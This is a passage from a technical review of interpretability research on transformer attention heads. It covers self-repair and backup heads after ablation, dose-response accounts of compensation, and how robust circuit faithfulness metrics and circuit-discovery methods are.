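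Ye explains this by redundancy among the bloats. On sorting, removing one bloat at a time caused an average drop of 3.1 points, while removing them jointly caused a drop of 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the joint drop divided by the average drop for one component. If the effects added up, the predicted drop for a group would be the sum of its members' drops. Ye doesn't state how many bloats each joint test removed. The ten models had 35 bloat heads in total, an average of 3.5 each, so the predicted drop from removing all of a model's bloats would be about 11 points. The joint drop would be about four times that.

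A fourfold gap is still large, but Ye reports no control that removes random groups of the same size. Removing three or four of a model's 16 heads might cause heavy losses whichever heads they are. The experiments show that the size of a weight gradient is an unreliable predictor of the effect of ablating a single head. They don't show how well attribution patching would have done, apart from a preliminary check on one model in which the gradient ranking had a correlation of −0.445 with activation patching.

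### Prunable heads

Single-head ablation first became widely known as a way to make models smaller. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel, Levy and Neubig, in their 2019 paper "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?", set heads to zero one at a time in BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little to performance. Many heads could be removed after training without much harm, but this doesn't show that those heads had been doing nothing.

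Huang cites the same work and warns that a head can be prunable and still do something specific to a task. Pruning tests whether a model still performs well without a head, while a circuit describes what the model does with the head present. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small feeds the induction mechanism in the indirect-object circuit, yet Wang found that mean-ablating it removed only 1.9% of the advantage from repetition on random tokens. The head is prunable by that measure, but it still supplied information on the prompts where Wang and colleagues traced it.

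A benchmark average can also hide a head that matters on only a few inputs. If a head is essential for 1% of the examples and irrelevant to the rest, removing it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. That loss may be acceptable to someone compressing the model, even though the head is essential to explaining how the model handles those examples.

A list of heads that can each be pruned alone does not show which ones can be pruned together, since two heads on the list may be backups for each other. Researchers who prune step by step therefore need to measure the remaining heads again after every removal.

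## Evidence from removing several heads: backups and self-repair

In GPT-2 small, the remaining heads can change a lot after the name movers, which copy the right name to the output, are removed. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together on indirect-object prompts. The three heads had a combined DLA of 2.52, almost as large as the model's logit difference of 2.57, but zeroing them lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, to 2.29.

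Researchers call this self-repair. After an ablation, later components change what they write, and the output partly recovers. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by subtracting the fall in the output from the direct contribution that the ablation removes. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the output by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. By this measure, self-repair in GPT-2 small restored 2.24 of the 2.52, or 89%.

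| Heads | DLA in the intact model | DLA without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

In Gong and colleagues' figures, the other 133 heads account for just as much of the repair as the backup name movers do, although the paper credits the repair to the backups. The paper doesn't break down the contribution of these 133 heads, which include the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. Those two heads lower the correct name's logit in the intact model and probably lower it less once the name movers are gone.

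Ablation scores change just as much, because the effect of removing a head depends on which other heads are present.

| Heads removed | Sum of their single-ablation effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the three name movers, which make most of the direct contribution, lowers the logit difference by 0.28, slightly less than the 0.30 from ablating the eight backups. Ablating both groups together lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. Each group looks unimportant when ablated alone because the other can largely stand in for it. Ablating a single backup lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average in the intact model and by 0.102 when the name movers have been removed.

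Head 10.6, a typical case, puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model, but its DLA is only +0.07. Removing the name movers raises its DLA to +0.21.

Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond in this way. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so they never receive anything the name movers write. Removing the name movers therefore can't change the output of 9.0 and 9.7, only how the final normalisation and later components process it.

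### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They tested factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, and computed every layer's direct contribution to the top token before and after each ablation.

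In McGrath and colleagues' examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, such as layer 18, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that the compensation is only partial.

Some late MLPs contributed to the repair by lowering the top token's logit less after the ablation than they do in the intact model.

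DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and might teach a model to compensate in this way. The effect must therefore have another cause.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models. In Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they also measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

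Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family, but on average it was never complete, so ablating these heads still caused a small, noticeable change in the logits. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but this effect had no clear relation to the change in the output after ablation.

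Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the final normalisation. To isolate its role, they ablated a head and froze the output of every later component, so that only the normalisation scale could change. The logits still recovered noticeably, because a smaller scale amplifies all the remaining contributions.

How often the scale falls depends on what replaces the head's output. Among the tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale fell on 91% when the researchers used output from other text, 99% when they used the head's mean output, and 100% when they used zeros. Some of the self-repair in zero-ablation studies may therefore result from using zeros as the replacement.

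Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally erase some of what a head wrote and stop doing so once the head is removed. A few neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts. Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. More speculatively, they suggest that each layer refines a running prediction, in which case later layers would correct some errors regardless of their cause.

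### Copy suppression and the softmax

Attention heads can also cause self-repair by suppressing less. Callum McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a token that the model already predicts, a behavior they call copy suppression. On indirect-object prompts, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction, and head 10.7 then lowers its logit. Removing the name movers leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the logit difference partly recovers.

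According to Rushing and Nanda, copy suppression explains part of the backup behaviour in this circuit. It is closer to the erasure case in the theory section than to an ordinary backup, because head 10.7 doesn't take over the copying.

In a 2025 paper introducing the gradient method GIM, Joakim Edin and colleagues describe another form of self-repair within a single head. The softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so when attention to one token falls, total attention to the others must rise.

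Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. Two of them have an attention score of 4 before the softmax, and each has a value of 2 in the direction of the right answer. The other eight have a score of 0 and a value of 0. The head writes 1.86 in that direction. If an ablation lowers one of the two high scores to 0, most of the freed attention moves to the other high-scoring token, and the head still writes 1.75. If both scores fall to 0, it writes only 0.40.

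If two earlier heads each produce one of these matches, both would look unimportant. Gradients underestimate both heads for the same reason, and GIM corrects for this by changing how the gradient passes through the softmax. There is no backup head here, so a search for heads that become more important wouldn't necessarily find anything.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a search for backups that compares each head's importance before and after the removal of a chosen primary set. For the name movers, their method, conditional co-ablation, has five steps:

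1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits for the whole vocabulary at the final token.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads by itself and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. With the name movers still missing, ablate each of the 141 heads again and measure the size of the further change.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

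The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also covers backups whose effect isn't mainly on the two names. Heads that are irrelevant or equally important in both conditions score near zero.

They tested how well the ranking picks out the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

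| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient scores | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, with the difference taken | 0.941 |
| The same gradient score | Both, with the difference taken | 0.938 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

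Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient score does almost as well as full ablation when calculated in both. Zero-ablation also widens the gap between single ablation and conditional co-ablation. With mean ablation, their AUCs rise to 0.753 and 0.974, respectively.

The last two rows show that measurements on the intact model can identify the backups, scoring well above 0.665. Co-activation, which measures whether the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers, nearly matches conditional co-ablation, and a head's attention to the right name does slightly better. This doesn't contradict the proof in the theory section, which covers only scores based on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect.

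Co-activation and attention to the right name succeed partly because of depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, they score 0.776 and 0.788 respectively, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. To use attention to the name, the researcher must also know beforehand what a name mover attends to.

The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but still makes many errors at the top. Only four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first 20. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two sizes instead of their difference does better, placing an average of 5.75 backups among the first eight heads and all of them among the first 20.

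The test could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but contribute little directly. The list contained three known backups and two other heads, 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444, so the result doesn't depend on the original labels.

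### The choice of the primary set

The method needs a primary set to start from. Gong and colleagues took theirs from the published circuit and treated finding one as a separate problem. A partial set is enough in this case, since removing one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94 and removing two gives 0.97. Including heads from outside the circuit does more harm than leaving out some name movers. Adding one outside head to the name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

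The researchers checked whether any comparable disturbance would expose the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the logits. These controls had an average AUC of 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads the researchers remove.

However, the controls match the name movers only in how much their removal changes the output after the repair. The name movers contribute 2.52 directly, and removing them lowers the output by 0.28. Another set whose removal has the same effect may have contributed far less directly, leaving later heads with a smaller loss to respond to. Matching the direct contribution as well would show whether the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers or to any loss of that size in the same direction.

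Normalisation explains only part of the backups' growing importance. When the researchers fixed every normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, the known backups kept 81% of the increase. Other heads' scores fell, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

### Freezing and completing the circuit

To test whether the backups' response sustains the output, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups contributed what they normally do but couldn't increase it. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' DLA had risen, perhaps because later components also compensated for the freezing.

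Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for a random set. The loss was larger for the eight heads chosen by co-activation (1.97) and the eight chosen by the gradient score (1.36), even though none of the gradient-score heads were known backups. A large loss therefore shows that the model depends on those heads responding, but doesn't show that they are the backups.

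The researchers then tested the circuit's completeness when the name movers are removed. Let r be the resulting fall in the logit difference. Incompleteness is the difference between r in the full model and r in the circuit, where the outputs of all heads outside the circuit are replaced by their averages. A circuit without backups should depend on the name movers more than the full model does.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
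|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the eight known backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that matter most once the name movers are gone | 0.18 |

Adding the heads from conditional co-ablation halved the gap. Ranking heads by their ablation effect with the name movers removed gave the best result, but that list contained only one of the known backups. Heads can therefore correct the circuit's response by a similar amount even if they aren't the ones that take over in the full model. The test also removes only one set of heads, whereas completeness requires agreement whichever subset of the circuit is removed.

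Removing the selected heads along with the name movers gave a weaker match. On individual prompts, the resulting logit difference was on average 0.99 away from its value after removing the known backups instead, compared with 1.24 for random sets. Removing the name movers and known backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 on average, so a distance of 0.99 does not closely reproduce that effect.

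### Other tasks and models

No other model has a list of known backups to compare with, so Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to the repair. They did this by removing a primary set of heads and freezing the head being measured at its intact output. They ran 12 tests, using name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads as primary sets. The conditional co-ablation score had a positive rank correlation with the measured repair in 11 of the 12, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the score predicts little about how much an individual head repairs.

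They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by a given score, then measured the drop in the log-probability of the repeated tokens. In all eight, the drop was larger when the ten heads were chosen by conditional co-ablation than when they were chosen at random.

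Simpler scores often did as well as conditional co-ablation. Plain single ablation chose a more damaging set in three of the eight models. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random sets, compared with 6.9 times for heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, dominates both averages. Removing a head that was important from the start also adds to the damage, so this test doesn't establish that the chosen heads are backups.

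### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already responding to the signal in the intact model. On their account, removing the signal takes away what these components were responding to, so compensation doesn't require a "backup" head that stays idle until another one fails.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal in steps. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and look at one component, the core, that carries much of the difference between them. Let a be its activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the other. With m as the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, they set the core to

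a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

The dose λ sets the core's activation. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation, and at λ = −1, it has the activation from the other prompt. At λ = 0, its activation is halfway between these two and carries no information about the answer.

Setting a core to a fixed value v gives it a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose its activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other. Replacing the 3 with the average, 2, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, which is a larger change than swapping in the opposite prompt's activation. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 instead, replacing the 2.1 with zero is a dose of −20. The same ablation can therefore be much stronger on some prompts than on others.

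For a later component r, the preprint proposes an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the right answer. To measure it, the researchers replace r's activation with its value on the paired prompt, whose core they have also set to dose λ, and record how far the logit difference falls. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope.

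Components with a positive slope are relays, which pass on the core's signal, and those with a negative slope are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the signal disappears. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a slope of −1.16 and a constant of about −1.78. According to the law, it contributes −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 at the midpoint and −0.62 after a full swap. It works against the right answer throughout, but its rise would look like repair to someone who measured only the output. A backup name mover can also have a negative slope, but its constant is large enough to make its contribution positive.

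### Sixty-eight of 81 components

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the task of judging whether a factual statement is true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons served as the core and accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They chose the later components from the weights alone, selecting those that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Most were MLP neurons, and the others were single directions in the outputs of attention heads.

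Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may be specific to components chosen for their vocabulary, and only 18 of the 68 belong to attention heads.

The count of 68 tests the slope, so it doesn't show that the response is a straight line. To test for a straight line, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted these points much better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held. The evidence thus supports a smooth and roughly proportional response to moderate changes.

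The normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three neurons that the researchers examined in detail. Rushing and Nanda suggest 30%, but they removed whole heads, which probably changes the length of the residual vector more than moving one or two neurons between natural values.

### Seven of ten heads in GPT-2 small

The test on GPT-2 small covers the same circuit as the co-ablation experiments. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and changed their outputs on 300 pairs of indirect-object prompts with the names exchanged. Ten heads on their list are in layers 10 and 11, where the change can reach them.

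| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, according to the preprint | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
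| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, the slope is too close to zero |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, the slope is too close to zero |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, seven times that of the next head. This supports the idea that reduced suppression accounts for much of the repair that the backups leave unexplained. Head 10.0 is one of the three original name movers, but it also contributes more as the other two weaken, so the line between primary heads and backups isn't sharp. (Head 11.6 is not one of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named, although it is on the second list that Gong and colleagues compiled.)

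Head 11.10's response seems to be curved because head 10.7, which feeds into it, changes at the same time. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response was linear, with a slope of −0.27.

Across the ten heads, the size of the slope had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well the name movers' output matches what the head's queries read, as measured from the weights. The keys and values showed no such relation. The name movers may therefore influence where the later heads attend, which could explain how those heads detect the change. But ten heads are too few to settle this, and the researchers didn't patch the individual paths.

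The result also depends partly on the measurement at λ = 1, the intact model. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head that the name movers can't influence appeared to have one. This is a weakness because the main claim is that the intact model lies on the same line as the altered models.

### Switches and slopes

The two accounts disagree about what a backup head does before anyone removes the name movers. Gong and colleagues describe it as dormant and say the removal activates it. Ahmad and colleagues hold that it always responds to the name movers, and that ablation only makes this response visible.

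A head can fit both descriptions. The toy backup in the theory section writes whatever the primary head doesn't supply, so it writes nothing in the intact model, but its output rises linearly as the primary head weakens. A head can thus contribute nothing in the intact model and still have a steep slope. The accounts conflict only over a head whose output stays flat under small changes to the name movers and rises once those changes pass some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a head would contradict their explanation, and that their results don't rule it out in other settings.

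They don't disagree about single-head scores either. The slope is a property of a pair, the core and the later component, and researchers measure it by changing one while observing the other. Conditional co-ablation does the same but removes the component completely. Both methods require the researcher to choose in advance which components to disturb.

Gong and colleagues reduced the output of all three name movers in steps of 25% and measured how much the logit difference fell when they also ablated a backup.

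| Reduction in the name movers' output | Average effect of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, as expected if the response is proportional, and there is no sign of a threshold. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could still fall close to a straight line if each head switched on at a different point on each prompt.

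To separate the accounts, a researcher would have to plot this response for individual heads and prompts. They should reduce the name movers' output in small steps, starting with a few per cent, and hold the normalisation scale and head 10.7 fixed so that they don't distort the curve. A standing response would appear at the first step, in proportion to the reduction, whereas with a switch the curve would stay flat and then rise. Head 10.6 would be the most informative head to test first, because its DLA tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, yet Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it.

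Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is noisy. If the counterweight account is right, self-repair varies between tokens partly because the same ablation is a different dose on each one. This could also be tested on indirect-object prompts, which, unlike ordinary training data, provide the paired text needed to calculate the dose. If repair still varied widely among prompts with the same dose, the affine law would not be enough to explain the variation.

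## Tests of whole circuits and of what a head carries

Researchers often judge a head score by how well it recovers a published circuit. Gong and colleagues checked their ranking against the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, and Yamagiwa and colleagues checked theirs against a list of 36 known heads. These comparisons rely on the published circuit being correct, but the main evidence for a circuit is usually its faithfulness score, which can change a great deal with the details of the test.

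### Six choices in a faithfulness test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the ablated activations
- which token positions to ablate
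- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then repeated the test of the indirect-object circuit with different ablation methods. In the original test, Wang and colleagues got 87% by ablating heads, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name prompts, and keeping to the circuit's token positions.

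| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

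The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating only the heads outside a circuit leaves all the connections between the heads inside it. For example, the previous-token heads can still write directly to the name movers, although the circuit has no such connection. Ablating edges removes these extra connections. The score then rose well above 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The extra connections must therefore have been lowering the logit difference overall, and the circuit as drawn matches the model less well than the 87% suggests.

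The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Percentages can be very large on prompts where the model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

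The replacement activations can also add information of their own. In a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt about another athlete reduced accuracy to 0%. Random guessing would give 33%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement pushed the model towards a wrong answer. (The researchers who proposed this circuit only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute them.)

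### When the ablation defines the task

Some of these choices have no correct answer, because they determine which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a small Tracr model, whose program they know exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information, so the circuit must then include the connection.

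Earlier researchers had used zero-ablation to define the correct circuit for this model, but the three search algorithms they tested replaced activations with those from other prompts. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and made all three algorithms work on edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

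A head score and a circuit can disagree because they use different ablations. Zero-ablation counts a contribution from a head that only signals that a name comes next. The indirect-object circuit shouldn't include that head, because Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of ablated heads with averages that already carry the signal.

### Scores that cancel across token positions

Most automatic methods for finding circuits give each connection one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with this. If a connection has an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero, and it ranks below connections that hardly matter anywhere. A connection with a large effect at one position can also rank below one with small effects at many positions.

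They measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using gradient estimates of each connection's effect. To test for cancellation, they ranked the connections twice, once letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions and once using absolute values, which can't cancel. Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied a single ranking method to different samples of prompts. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

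Their method scores each connection separately at each position, including the connections through which a head brings information from one position to another. This is easy when all prompts have the same structure. For prompts of different lengths, the researchers divide the text into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can propose the spans, and it did about as well as people when the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the model being studied.

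On the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction comes from how the researchers count, because an ordinary circuit includes each of its connections at every position. Still, the cancellation result applies directly to head scores. A head that helps at one token and hurts at another could score near zero, which would hide both effects.

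### Scoring nodes and scoring edges

A head score is a score for a node, while a circuit also specifies edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how much this matters. They built circuits from node scores and from edge scores, then measured the faithfulness of each as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If f is 1, the circuit C matches the full model. They calculated f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and took the area between the curve and the line f = 1. A perfect method would score 0. Both columns of scores in the table come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect.

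| Model and task | Edge scores | Node scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, simple multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, difficult science questions | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Node scores did much worse on every task, and on the science questions they were hardly better than random. Mueller and colleagues think the main reason is that their measure of circuit size counts all the outgoing edges of each included node, so a circuit made of nodes can't be as small as one made of selected edges.

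Small circuits can't be the whole explanation, though. The area gives equal weight to every circuit size, so circuits with up to a fifth of the edges can add at most 0.2 to the total, as long as f stays between 0 and 1. A total of 0.38 means the node circuits also differed from the model at larger sizes. A ranking of nodes may still contain the right heads, but it can't distinguish a head's useful connections from its others.

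Scoring edges doesn't solve the problem of interactions. Patching each edge individually gives its exact effect, yet circuits built from these effects scored 0.49 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, compared with 0.15 for circuits built from gradient estimates. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow. They also note that the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together, a limit that also applies to heads.

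Unstable scores also cause errors. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) followed up on the benchmark in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They recalculated edge scores on repeated random samples of the data to find edges with consistent scores. This and two other changes together produced more faithful circuits.

### Prompts on which a circuit fails

A circuit can match the model well on average and still behave quite differently from it on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts in tests of three published circuits: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit, which a four-layer model without MLPs uses to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

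Each circuit was tested on a million prompt pairs, which combined each of 1,000 task prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each pair, the model ran on the task prompt while every edge outside the circuit carried activations from the corrupted prompt. The test measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
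|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The prompts on which the indirect-object circuit performed worst were ordinary sentences, many of them about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is plausible, but confirming it would require finding those parts and intervening on them.

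For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" even though the word didn't appear in the task prompt. The ablation supplied the wrong answer, as in the sports example. But this could only happen because edges outside the circuit strongly influence the output, and a complete circuit should include such edges.

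The greater-than circuit did better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. Its worst cases were also predictable. They combined a late starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt whose early year allows almost any.

This test is stricter than the original one for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names, while this test measures KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The corrupted prompts could also mention a different place and object, not just different names. This probably explains why even the average divergence is so high. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an average of 5.15 means the circuit typically gives the model's likely tokens about 170 times less probability than the model does. So the circuit may choose correctly between the two names but still reproduce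 the model's full prediction poorly.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This puts a limit on how badly the circuit does on all but 1% of prompts from the same source. It puts no limit on the worst prompt, or on other kinds of prompt. The indirect-object prompts, for example, included only eight different objects.

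### Many circuits for one task

Franco and colleagues found that the signals within the indirect-object circuit change with the order of the names. In the preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask whether there is a single circuit to find even when the task and the prompt's structure stay the same.

In their main task, which is copying, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They took three samples of prompts for each condition and searched for a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

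The ACDC algorithm starts with the full model and tests the edges one by one. It replaces an edge's activation with one from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. If two routes can each do the task, the one ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. It deletes the first because removing it barely changes the output, then keeps the second because the task now depends on it. Small differences between samples of prompts can also change which route it keeps.

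The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
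| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. That is not enough to conclude that the models process rare and common words differently, because two samples from the same band already produce very different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap is 0.385, so two circuits of equal size share only about 56% of their edges.

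Each of these circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases. To test whether the differences between bands mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that ACDC had found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. The researchers call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised but the edges that set them apart help with all kinds of words.

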